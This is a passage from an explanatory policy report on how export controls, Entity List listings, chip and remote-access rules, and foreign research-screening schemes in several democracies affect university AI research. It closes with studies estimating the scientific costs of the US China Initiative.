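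Showing that the PLA had lost something would be much harder. Researchers could test whether Chinese defence laboratories that lost American partners fell behind similar laboratories that never had any. They could also look for Chinese assessments, like the document that credited an American professor with helping China's weapons research. An internal report that a project had stalled after an American partner withdrew would be stronger evidence than several hundred terminations. Intelligence agencies may have such reports, but they have not published any.

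## Can export controls reach university research?

Most research-security rules don't apply to a professor who takes no federal money, but export controls do. They cover anyone who sends certain goods or information abroad, and a deliberate breach can bring up to 20 years in prison. They tightly restrict equipment and confidential designs but barely restrict published papers and code, which make up most of what machine learning researchers produce.

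### What needs a licence

The United States has two main sets of export controls. The State Department controls weapons and military equipment under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls dual-use items and most ordinary goods under the Export Administration Regulations. Both sets cover goods, software and technical information such as blueprints. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and a laptop can go to most of the world without one.

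An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If a professor in Ohio shows a Chinese doctoral student a company's confidential design for an advanced AI chip, the law treats this as sending the design to China, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule covers technical information and source code. The professor can still let the student run programs on an advanced chip in the campus computer room, because this doesn't teach the student how to make one. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

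The Commerce Department determines nationality by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the State Department counts every citizenship the person has ever held. If a student left China as a child and became a Canadian citizen, Commerce would treat them as Canadian for work on a dual-use sensor, but State would still treat them as Chinese for work on a missile part.

Drone researchers run into these rules more often than most computer scientists do. Stony Brook University, in *Drones (UAS) in Research*, asks staff to seek advice before sharing unpublished drone code with foreign colleagues. The University of Montana, in *Export Controls*, reminds researchers that the aviation regulator's permission to fly a drone does not allow them to transfer it to a foreign national.

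### Why most papers are exempt

The Commerce Department has written the principle of the 1985 directive, known as NSDD-189, into its regulations. Technology and software fall outside the controls if they result from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Research counts as fundamental only if scientists ordinarily publish and widely share that kind of work, and the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or national-security reasons. A sponsor can read a draft to protect a patent or remove its own secrets, but the project loses the exclusion if the sponsor can veto the paper.

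Neither the subject of the research nor its funder affects this test. Varshney's Air Force-funded paper with Xidian's radar laboratory would almost certainly have qualified. Published information is exempt in any case, so putting code or trained weights on a public website normally requires no licence, even if everyone knows the PLA will download them.

The exclusion probably covers more than published papers. The regulations treat results as intended for publication as long as the researchers are free to publish them. That seems to include the failed experiments and practical tips that are never published, which are the part of joint research that worries critics most.

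The exemption for published research does not cover equipment or a company's confidential information shared with a laboratory. For example, a professor can publish an algorithm for steering a drone but may need a licence to ship the drone to a co-author abroad.

In January 2020 the Commerce Department came closer than usual to controlling machine learning itself when it began to require a licence to export certain programs for analysing satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. The temporary control applied to software that let a user mark examples of an object on screen, trained a neural network on them and then searched for the object in other images. The boat-spotting student's program does something similar, but the student could still have published the code. The control mainly affected companies that sold finished software.

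A government that wanted to end the exemption would probably have to fight professors in court. In the 1990s Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he would need a licence, although he could publish the same code in a printed textbook without one. Junger sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court did not rule out all restrictions on code, and the department had already loosened its encryption rules. Still, officials who wanted to license papers on object detection would have to explain why a judge should treat those papers differently from Junger's code.

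### What an Entity List entry does

The Commerce Department can also restrict particular recipients, including universities. A committee of officials from several departments, including the Pentagon, can add a foreign organisation to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove it. Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will judge applications. For Chinese universities with military ties, the entry usually covers everything subject to the regulations and sets a presumption of refusal, so they can lose access even to goods that any school could buy.

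In 2020, soon after the department listed Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University, their staff and students lost the use of MATLAB, a program that engineers around the world use for calculations and simulation. Its American maker, MathWorks, had withdrawn the universities' licences. By the end of that year all of the Seven Sons were on the list.

The table shows what an American professor may legally do with a colleague at a university whose entry covers everything subject to the regulations.

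| Activity | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Publishing a joint paper and its code | No |
| Discussing results that both are free to publish | Generally not |
| Downloading software that the listed university has released | No |
| Lending an American-made camera or sensor | Yes |
| Supplying a copy of commercial simulation software | Yes |
| Passing on a company's confidential design | Yes |

The third row follows from the list's purpose, which is to restrict what a listed body receives. For instance, Americans could still legally download the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's models after the department added the academy to the list in March 2025.

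American partners often withdraw even when they could legally continue. A joint project seldom consists only of papers, so a university has to check every instrument, program and borrowed dataset that might change hands. A mistake could bring a large fine, while the benefit of continuing is usually another paper. The Pentagon's risk review also discourages collaboration, because a professor may have to explain to the Air Force a legal paper written with a colleague in Harbin. Conference organisers also have to work out which government list forbids what, as a dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS showed.

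These withdrawals make the list more powerful than its legal text, but less precise. The Commerce Department can't easily assure a mathematics department in Harbin that its American collaborators may keep working with it.

A listed university can also own companies, and American suppliers need to know whether they can sell to them. Traditionally, the restrictions on a listed owner did not automatically apply to a legally distinct subsidiary. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* explains how the Commerce Department tried to close this gap in September 2025. The department extended the restrictions to any entity at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed owners, with their stakes added together. If two listed universities each owned 30 per cent of a robot maker, the restrictions would apply to the robot maker too.

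The department suspended the rule about six weeks later, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the department extended it to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). For now, suppliers have to consider the facts of each case instead of applying the 50 per cent test. Even if the rule returns, it will have little effect on the universities themselves, because Chinese state universities belong to ministries or provinces, not to listed companies.

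### Chips in public tenders

Chips seem to be the best target for export controls because only a few firms can make the most advanced ones and, as physical objects, they can't be downloaded. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI systems. It widened the restrictions in November 2023 to cover slower versions that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

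Chinese universities kept buying the chips, and some advertised the purchases. In January 2024, Reuters reported finding more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies bought A100s. The table lists some of the purchases and requests Reuters described.

| Buyer | Date | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | December 2022 | One A100 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | May 2023 | Six A100s, to train a deep-learning model |
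| Tsinghua University | Between the 2022 ban and January 2024 | About 80 A100s |
| Chongqing University | Tender in December 2023, delivery in January 2024 | One A100, which had to be new |
| Unnamed PLA body in Wuxi | October 2023 and January 2024 | Sought three A100s, then one H100 |

The first two buyers were already on the Entity List, so they were subject to two sets of restrictions. The suppliers were mostly little-known Chinese firms, and Reuters found neither Nvidia nor its approved retailers among them. Buying the chips is legal in China, which is probably why universities were willing to publish the tenders.

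Reuters reported in April 2024 that ten Chinese bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had also obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside complete servers made by Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. The tender notices dated from the three months after the November 2023 rules took effect. Some of the servers may have been in China before then, and the notices do not show that the manufacturers broke the law.

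This is strong evidence that the controls leak, because the buyers reported the purchases. It is weaker evidence of how much they leak, because the tenders leave out secret purchases and anything a university bought without a public notice, and the PLA body's requests show only what it wanted.

The quantities are small, but they can be enough for the sort of work universities sell to the PLA. The Llama model behind ChatBIT has 13 billion weights. At two bytes each, they need 26 gigabytes of memory, and a single A100 has 40 or 80. A group with six A100s could comfortably fine-tune such a model on 100,000 records. It could also train a vision program to find patrol boats or a small controller for a swarm.

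The chip shortage limits universities that want to train a large model from scratch, and it probably limits companies such as DeepSeek more, since they need thousands of chips. The controls may therefore affect the PLA mainly by limiting the companies whose models it wants to use, and only a little by limiting its university contractors. The restrictions still make research harder for Chinese professors, who have to buy chips from obscure dealers, often without a manufacturer's warranty, and have fewer chips for large experiments than a well-funded American laboratory.

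American policy on chips has also become less consistent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for considering licences to sell some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. The conditions include independent laboratory tests of each shipment, non-military use and checks on remote customers. A military-linked university should not meet the requirement for non-military use, yet the one in Baptista's report got H200s anyway. More legal sales to China would give grey-market dealers more chips to divert, though the records do not prove that this university's chips came from a licensed sale.

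In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences for advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the requirement by taking delivery at an office in Singapore.

### Renting instead of buying

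Until November 2026 a Chinese laboratory could avoid the chip controls by renting time over the internet on chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

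That changed on 19 November, when a new rule took effect. It aims to stop companies from evading the controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to customers headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials will decide on licence applications case by case.

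"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. One can work out a chip's figure roughly by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores

312 × 16 = 4,992

and the threshold equals about 2,400 A100s. For the H100, which scores about 15,800, it is roughly 760 chips.

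Few university projects come near that threshold. The 80 or so A100s that Tsinghua bought over more than a year would reach only about a thirtieth of it. A professor in Xi'an could rent that much computing power abroad without triggering the rule, unless officials add the university's use to that of a data centre's other Chinese customers. Linked data centres that work as a single system count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold and the method of adding up usage as matters for companies to raise.

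It is also unclear how the rule applies to universities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to restricted customers sometimes as "companies" and sometimes as an "entity". Only the second term clearly covers a state university. A cautious data centre operator would probably treat Tsinghua like Alibaba until officials say otherwise.

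The licence requirement has other gaps. It concerns overseas data centres, so it does not clearly cover computing time that a Chinese customer rents on a machine in Virginia. It applies only if the exporter knows about the prohibited use, although the department expects exporters to investigate who owns their customers. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for people to see, are exempt.

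The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but universities there are not American-owned. A laboratory in São Paulo may therefore have to wait for a licence because dealers elsewhere have passed chips on.

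Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. It is too early to judge the rule's effects. It may well slow Chinese AI companies that rely on foreign data centres, but it is unlikely to affect a university that rents a few dozen chips.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to control trained models as well as chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials feared that a rival could steal or buy the weights.

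The control would not have come close to covering universities. Even at their theoretical top speed, Tsinghua's 80 A100s would need well over a century to carry out 10²⁶ operations. The control would not have stopped the PLA from using Llama either, because it exempted openly released models. The exemption made sense for a licensing system, since an exporter can't screen anonymous downloads.

Companies never had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. They were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The department formally repealed it in the November 2026 rule on remote access, and removed the special category for model weights from its control list. A university that trains a model and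 publishes the weights is in much the same legal position as one that publishes a paper.

### Drone swarms in Zurich

Arms-export rules can affect a university much more than dual-use rules, even outside the United States. The best-known example is Davide Scaramuzza's group at the University of Zurich, which develops AI that lets drones fly through forests and buildings without satellite navigation. DARPA has funded some of its work. The group has reportedly halted research on drone swarms because of American arms rules, though neither the university nor the State Department appears to have confirmed this publicly.

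Export controls could plausibly reach university research. The American list of military equipment includes control systems that let drones fly as a swarm. According to Florida International University's *Unmanned Aircraft Vehicles and Systems*, a swarm means drones that interact "to avoid collisions and stay together", or that coordinate targeting if they carry weapons. Unarmed drones that search a collapsed building together could fit the first half of that definition.

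Swarm research at a Swiss laboratory falls under American export law only if it has some connection to the United States, such as American parts, technical data or staff. The University of Zurich warns its researchers that a product can come under US rules if American components make up at least 10 or 25 per cent of it, and gives the example of a drone that uses US software for control. Those thresholds come from the dual-use rules. The arms rules have no minimum, so one controlled part can bring a whole drone under them.

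A university in Zurich is also at a disadvantage compared with an American one. The arms regulations have their own exclusion for fundamental research, but it covers only work at accredited universities in the United States. A group in Pittsburgh that works with controlled technical data can rely on the exclusion for results it means to publish, while a group in Zurich with the same data would need legal advice.

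Swiss researchers must also follow Swiss export controls. The University of Zurich lists publication and research contracts among the activities these controls can affect, and tells staff that academic freedom does not exempt them. EPFL in Lausanne warns in *Export Control* that emails and informal discussions of unpublished work can count as exports.

The group had reason to think about weapons before any American lawyer became involved. Swissinfo reported that the group's drones closely resembled a product of the Israeli arms maker Elbit. That product could search a building and was technically able to attack without a human decision. "When my team and I saw the Elbit video, we were shocked," Scaramuzza said. The resemblance does not show that Elbit used the Zurich research, since several laboratories were working on the same problem. If Elbit did use it, its engineers could have taken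 everything they needed from published papers, which export licensing would not have covered.

The benefit of halting swarm research in Zurich would therefore be uncertain. A halt would keep the group's future methods from every military, but Chinese universities already sell swarm software to the PLA, and other laboratories publish on the subject. The loss would be clearer, because rescue services that might have used the drones would have to wait for someone else to build them.

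Andrew Reddie, who runs a research group on security risks at Berkeley, told Swissinfo's *Switzerland's drone dilemma* that export controls are hard to enforce on software. Auterion, the PX4 spin-out, for example, moved its headquarters to Virginia and says its Zurich office works only on civilian products. The Swiss economics ministry confirmed that Swiss controls still apply to whatever companies develop in Switzerland. Those controls can cover Auterion's new products, but PX4 was public years before the company existed.

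## How do other democracies screen foreign research ties?

Export controls don't cover most joint research, so several democracies have added their own checks on foreign partners and visiting researchers. These checks differ mainly in who makes the decision.

| Where | Who decides | What triggers a check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal research funders, using government lists | A grant application in a sensitive field | In force |
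| Britain | The Foreign Office | A postgraduate place or research job in a sensitive subject, for most nationalities | In force |
| Netherlands | A government screening body | Access to sensitive technology at a university or institute | Proposal, under revision |
| European Union | The university | The university's own view of the risk | Advice to member states, not binding |
| Australia | The university, in most cases | The university's own view of the risk | Voluntary guidelines |

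### Canada's two lists

Canada's policy on *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern*, which took effect on 1 May 2024, applies when a university seeks a federal grant to advance a sensitive technology. Nobody working on the grant may belong to, or receive money or other support from, an institution connected to a foreign military or security service that could threaten Canada's national security. Applicants must attest that they comply.

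One Canadian government list names over 100 foreign institutions, according to *Canada identifies over 100 foreign institutions that pose a national security threat* by Kharon, a company that sells data on such risks. The institutions are in China, Iran and Russia, according to OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations JSON*, a page in a public database of sanctions lists. The other list covers the sensitive fields, and its entry for AI and big data includes machine learning, computer vision and language processing.

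Canada's rule applies only when a project matches both a list of research fields and a list of institutions, so it avoids one weakness of the Pentagon's risk review, which ignores the subject of the research. A Canadian soil scientist can usually bring a colleague from a listed university into a project, while a computer scientist with a grant for a new vision method can't. The rule covers only work that aims to advance a listed field, so a biologist who uses an existing program to count cells probably falls outside it. But almost every machine learning grant aims to advance the field, so for machine learning professors the policy amounts to a list of forbidden institutions.

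Such a rule is at least quick to apply, since an applicant can look up an institution in minutes and needs no separate certificate. University Affairs' *Universities welcome clarity on national security rules* describes a favourable reaction on campus. The number of rejected applications would be a poor measure of the policy's effect, because a professor who finds a partner on the list will normally drop that partner before applying.

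According to OpenSanctions, the list applies only to this grant policy, so a professor can still work with a listed university using other funding. As worded, the ban doesn't penalize researchers for past joint papers, whereas the Pentagon's review can. The Government of Canada acknowledges that partners not on the list may still pose risks, and encourages universities to check those partners themselves.

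### Britain's checks on individuals

Britain screens people instead of institutions. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), foreigners need a certificate from the Foreign Office before starting postgraduate study or research in certain subjects. The scheme is meant to keep out people who might use what they learn to help develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms. Citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are exempt.

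The subject of the course or job determines who must apply, and officials then consider the applicant. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, said in a parliamentary debate that AI was one of the subjects that could require approval (Hansard, 2026). The scheme does not separate military from civilian machine learning in advance, so a doctoral student who wants to find tumours in scans may have to apply just like one who wants to find boats.

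The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025* gives the number of decisions. The rates in the table are refusals as a share of all decisions.

| Applicants in 2025 | Approved | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| Researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| Total | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

Officials cleared about 21 people for each one they refused. Researchers may have fared worse than students because research jobs tend to be more specialised than taught master's courses, but the government doesn't give reasons or say how many refusals concerned AI.

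These figures don't cover everyone who applied. The Foreign Office had received 33,945 applications by 13 November 2025, according to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). That is over 4,000 more than it decided in the whole year. Withdrawn and unfinished applications probably account for most of the gap.

Officials aim to decide within 30 working days, or six weeks. They missed that target for 670 of the 33,945 applications, or 2 per cent. Chamberlain told MPs about delays of up to six months, and *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (Times Higher Education, 2022) gave the same figure. The official figures and the reports of long delays can both be right, since MPs and reporters hear from the people who wait longest.

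Even a decision that meets the target can come too late, because the student must then apply for a visa, which takes more time. St Andrews issues the confirmation of acceptance needed for the visa only once the check is complete, as Chamberlain clarified in Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2026). The scheme affected the start dates of a tenth of the university's ATAS students, five times the national share of late decisions. Universities also told the Russell Group, which represents research-intensive universities, that some researchers had given up and gone to other countries.

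A Syrian academic at St Andrews missed his father's funeral even though he got a decision within six weeks. His father died while officials were checking his visa renewal, and the Home Office told him that if he left the country he would have to start both applications again. When Chamberlain's team rang the Foreign Office helpline, the person who answered didn't know what ATAS was. The minister replying to the debate said that officials had expedited the case and finished it in about 14 days. Six days after the debate, another minister said in a written answer that no new service standard was necessary.

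It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether refusals are distributed fairly. In UK Parliament's *China* (2023), a minister declined to give the number of Chinese applicants refused, saying the government doesn't publish decisions by country because the scheme is "country-agnostic". The scheme does, however, exempt some nationalities. In 2010, someone requested a breakdown of refusals by nationality and subject. ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011) records that the information regulator let the Foreign Office withhold it on national-security grounds. The Information Tribunal dismissed an appeal, and wrote in its ruling that an applicant's nationality "may well be relevant" to a decision.

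Refusal rates by nationality wouldn't show whether the screening is fair. Chinese applicants might have a higher rate because officials are prejudiced against them, or because more of them come from universities that train weapons engineers. A better test would compare applicants of different nationalities who wanted to study the same subject and had similar employers, but only the Foreign Office has the files to do this. No one appears to have published an independent evaluation of whether officials refuse the right people.

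ATAS also covers only people who study or work in Britain. A lecturer at a Chinese defence university can write a paper with a British colleague by email without a certificate. The scheme therefore probably had little effect on many of the joint papers by British researchers and PLA-linked institutes that Strider counted.

### The Dutch attempt to screen everyone

In April 2025 the Dutch government published a bill to screen people who would have access to sensitive knowledge at universities and research institutes. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the bill covered scientists and master's students of any origin, and that AI was among the fields included. Justis, an agency of the justice ministry, would have run the checks.

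By June 2026 the Dutch government had decided that the bill would not work. The education minister, Rianne Letschert, told parliament in *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026) that such broad screening was not feasible. The main difficulty was deciding which work was sensitive enough to require it. Without a sharp definition, universities might have sent far more people for screening than necessary, overwhelming the agencies and lengthening the wait.

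Sensitive AI research is hard to identify because it can change quickly. A uranium enrichment laboratory can remain sensitive for decades, but the sensitive part of a computer science department might be one doctoral project this year and a different one next year, and the code may be public by then. Letschert wrote that such judgements need people who understand both the latest science and national security, and that these people are scarce and scattered across many organisations.

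The bill would have let universities decide which of their departments needed screening. But government lawyers concluded that the universities would have to announce these decisions publicly, which would have shown foreign intelligence services where the country's most sensitive laboratories were. Letschert therefore wants the government to decide, but it doesn't yet know which office could do this. The education inspectorate, which was supposed to enforce the law, couldn't say whether it was able to, partly because it was unsure what "access" meant.

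The Dutch governing parties had agreed to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU. That would have reduced the number of people screened, but the previous minister had already told parliament that it was legally untenable. So the government can't simply copy the British exemptions. Screening everyone treats nationalities equally but needs much more capacity, and the obvious way to shrink the scheme is to select people by nationality. Letschert is studying a narrower scheme and possible alternatives, and promised parliament an update after the summer.

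For now, Dutch universities mostly decide for themselves. Since 2022 they have been able to ask a national advice desk about a partner or an appointment, and several ministries and the intelligence services contribute to its answers. The Dutch education ministry's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) reports that the desk has given more than 640 opinions in four years and that a recent evaluation found it effective. The evaluation also found that universities wanted more concrete help with complicated cases. These findings concern the quality of the advice and don't show whether a foreign military lost access to anything.

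Advice can still stop a lot of research. The ministry cites a 2025 report by the broadcaster NOS that hundreds of partnerships and job applications had fallen through after university security teams advised against them. The figure isn't directly comparable with Britain's 1,343 refusals, because it combines partnerships with job applications and nobody had to record the cases in the same way. Rejected job applicants may also never learn that security was the reason. Some Dutch institutions told the ministry that they felt their academic freedom had shrunk, while a growing number saw the checks as protection against covert foreign influence.

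### Guidance in the European Union and Australia

In May 2024, the EU's member states agreed on a recommendation that makes universities primarily responsible for the risks of their foreign partnerships. Universities should weigh together their own weaknesses (such as dependence on a partner's money), the field of research, the partner's country and the partner institution. The recommendation sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't require anyone to count refusals.

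AI projects come under screening because of their field. In 2023 the European Commission put AI among the four technologies most likely to present sensitive and immediate risks, and gave computer vision, language processing and object recognition as examples. Those cover much of a computer science department's work. Under the recommendation, however, the field alone isn't enough to judge a project, and a university should treat object recognition research with a Norwegian hospital very differently from the same research with a Chinese radar laboratory.

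Under the recommendation, governments should be "country-agnostic", as the British minister said ATAS was, and avoid discrimination. Yet its warning signs about a partner's country include an "aggressive civil-military fusion strategy", which plainly describes China. This is probably a sensible compromise, because a professor in Leuven will still know to look at China first, and a rule about behaviour can also cover a country that adopts the same policy later.

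How well this works depends heavily on where the university is. The European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026) finds that policy development varies greatly between and within member states. Denmark has a forum where its security service briefs all the universities, and Portugal's intelligence service set up a unit for science and technology in March 2025. CESAER (2025), an association of universities of science and technology that supports "proportionate, risk-based measures", says the first step for other universities may be a single contact point.

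The Commission wrote the Monitor to encourage governments that had signed up to the policy, so it is not an independent evaluation. The Commission says the Monitor concentrates on interesting initiatives rather than remaining gaps, and calls it descriptive, "not a scientific study". Most of the information dates from the first half of 2025, and Croatia sent none.

Australian universities make most decisions about foreign research ties, but ministers can block some of them. Australia adopted guidelines on foreign interference in 2019 and revised them in 2021. A taskforce of officials and university leaders wrote them, and universities decide how to apply them. The government separately publishes a list of critical technologies that includes AI. In December 2020 the education minister refused five research grants on national-security grounds, and a law passed that month lets the foreign minister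 cancel public universities' agreements with foreign governments.

### The same lecturer in three cities

Suppose the Chinese lecturer from the boat-spotting example wants to join a grant with a group in Toronto. If the lecturer's university is on the Canadian list, the lecturer can't join, even without ever having done military work, but a colleague from an unlisted university that sells algorithms to the PLA could. Everyone would know the same day, and the check would cost the government almost nothing.

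If the lecturer applied for a job in Edinburgh, the Foreign Office could look at both people's careers and in principle tell them apart. This would usually take up to six weeks, and longer for complicated cases, which probably include most people with a defence university on their CV. The check also depends on the quality of the information available. A Dutch study of how institutions vet new students and staff found that they check CVs and references less than identity documents. Someone who left a defence laboratory off a CV might get through, unless the intelligence services already knew about it.

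In Delft, the university would decide, perhaps after asking the national desk. University staff know the project better than any ministry does, so they could let the lecturer join the work on public data without access to an unpublished tracking program. But they may not read Chinese, and they may want the lecturer's skills or the partner's money. Another Dutch university could decide the opposite about the same person, and neither would have to explain its decision publicly.

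Each country's decision also affects its neighbours. Letschert warned that sensitive Dutch knowledge could still leak through close partner countries if their rules were weaker. Screening researchers at a Dutch university also achieves little if engineers from a partner company use the same technology unscreened. The lecturer whom Edinburgh turned away could apply to a laboratory elsewhere in Europe that works with the Edinburgh group, and that laboratory might never hear about the refusal.

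## What have the restrictions cost science?

Nobody keeps a record of the joint projects that screening prevents, so economists and political scientists estimate the loss from papers, grants and CVs. Most of their evidence comes from the United States, where the government began prosecuting academics over ties to China in 2018.

### The China Initiative

Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, launched the China Initiative that November to stop Chinese economic espionage. The Justice Department brought 77 cases under it, by MIT Technology Review's count. About two dozen of the defendants were academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Prosecutors typically accused these scientists of hiding a Chinese post or grant from an American funding agency. Few of their cases involved spying.

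Many of these cases failed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, after a jury could not agree on a verdict. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that most of the cases against scientists of Chinese descent ended in acquittals or hung juries, which is slightly imprecise because some, like Chen's, never reached trial. Prosecutors did win some cases. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal investigators about his role in the Thousand Talents Plan.

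The Justice Department closed the China Initiative in February 2022. It cited a perception that the programme treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal, and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that prosecutors had found little or no evidence of trade secrets reaching China.

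The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a separate campaign that reached more scientists. In August 2018 its director wrote to American universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and the agency then asked them about individual researchers. *Science* reported in 2023 that universities had found no support for the agency's suspicions in only 14 of 246 cases. In more than 60 per cent of the cases, the scientist left the university or lost the chance to apply for NIH grants for a long period. A later director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues, according to *Pandora's Box*.

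### Comparing scientists before and after

A drop in output after 2018 doesn't prove that the campaigns caused it, because research output changes every year for many reasons. Researchers therefore compare scientists who had ties to China with similar scientists who did not:

effect = (change for the exposed group) − (change for the comparison group)

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared American life scientists exposed to the tensions with a comparison group. They measured citations in natural logarithms, so a small difference is roughly a percentage. After 2018 average citations fell by 0.87 in the comparison group, because newer papers have had less time to be cited, and by 0.96 in the exposed group. The estimated effect is the difference of 0.09, or about 9 per cent fewer citations for the exposed group. Adjusting for differences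 such as earlier output raises the estimate to about 10 per cent.

Other teams have applied the method to grants and careers. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the funding of American scientists across the sciences and engineering. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) examined researchers in China who had relied on American co-authors. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used online CVs and publication records to follow students and researchers whose names suggested Chinese ethnicity.

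| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with co-authors in China | 78,086 with foreign co-authors, none in China | Papers down 2%, citations down 10% |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese colleagues | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | US federal funding down 17.5% |
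| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | Citations down 6%, papers in top journals down 9% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Doctoral students with Chinese names | Doctoral students with other names | 15% less likely to enrol in the US |
| Flynn and colleagues | US researchers with Chinese names | US researchers with other names | Productivity down 8–11% |

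Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, who described losing grants, students and collaborators. Several had become less willing to start projects with colleagues in China and had lost time moving to other topics.

Li and colleagues found the same shift to new topics in the publication data. Their example is Chen, who turned from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Changing topic protected some scientists' funding, but it did little for people of Asian descent, those early in their careers or those in the most sensitive fields. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the exposed group had stopped publishing, against 5 per cent of the comparison group, and the losses were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and physics. (Three of the four researchers behind these figures work at Chinese universities, two of them at Xi'an Jiaotong, which is on the Section 1286 list.)

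Funding may have fallen because agencies rejected more applications from these scientists or because the scientists stopped applying, and there is evidence for both. In an experiment reported in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed American policymakers and scientists research proposals that differed only in whether a key partner was based in China or Germany. Both groups, including scientists of Asian descent, were less willing to give unconditional support to the proposal with the partner in China.

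For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. According to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the work, *Reverse Brain Drain?*, 45 per cent of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of this group feared legal trouble over mistakes on the forms. Of all respondents, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country.

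The survey had no comparison group and no earlier round, so it can't show how much the China Initiative changed these feelings. Many respondents also cited anti-Asian violence, which rose during the pandemic. Using publication records, Xie and colleagues found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and that by 2021 two-thirds of those leaving went to China. But Chinese universities were also offering more money and prestige by then.

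### The students who went elsewhere

The largest loss may be doctoral students. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost 5,760 Chinese students who would have started science and engineering doctorates there between 2016 and 2019. About 83 per cent of such students used to take their first job in the United States, so roughly 4,800 of those lost would probably have stayed to work there. Students from the best universities were the most likely not to come. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead of staying in China, so improvements in Chinese universities can't fully explain the change.

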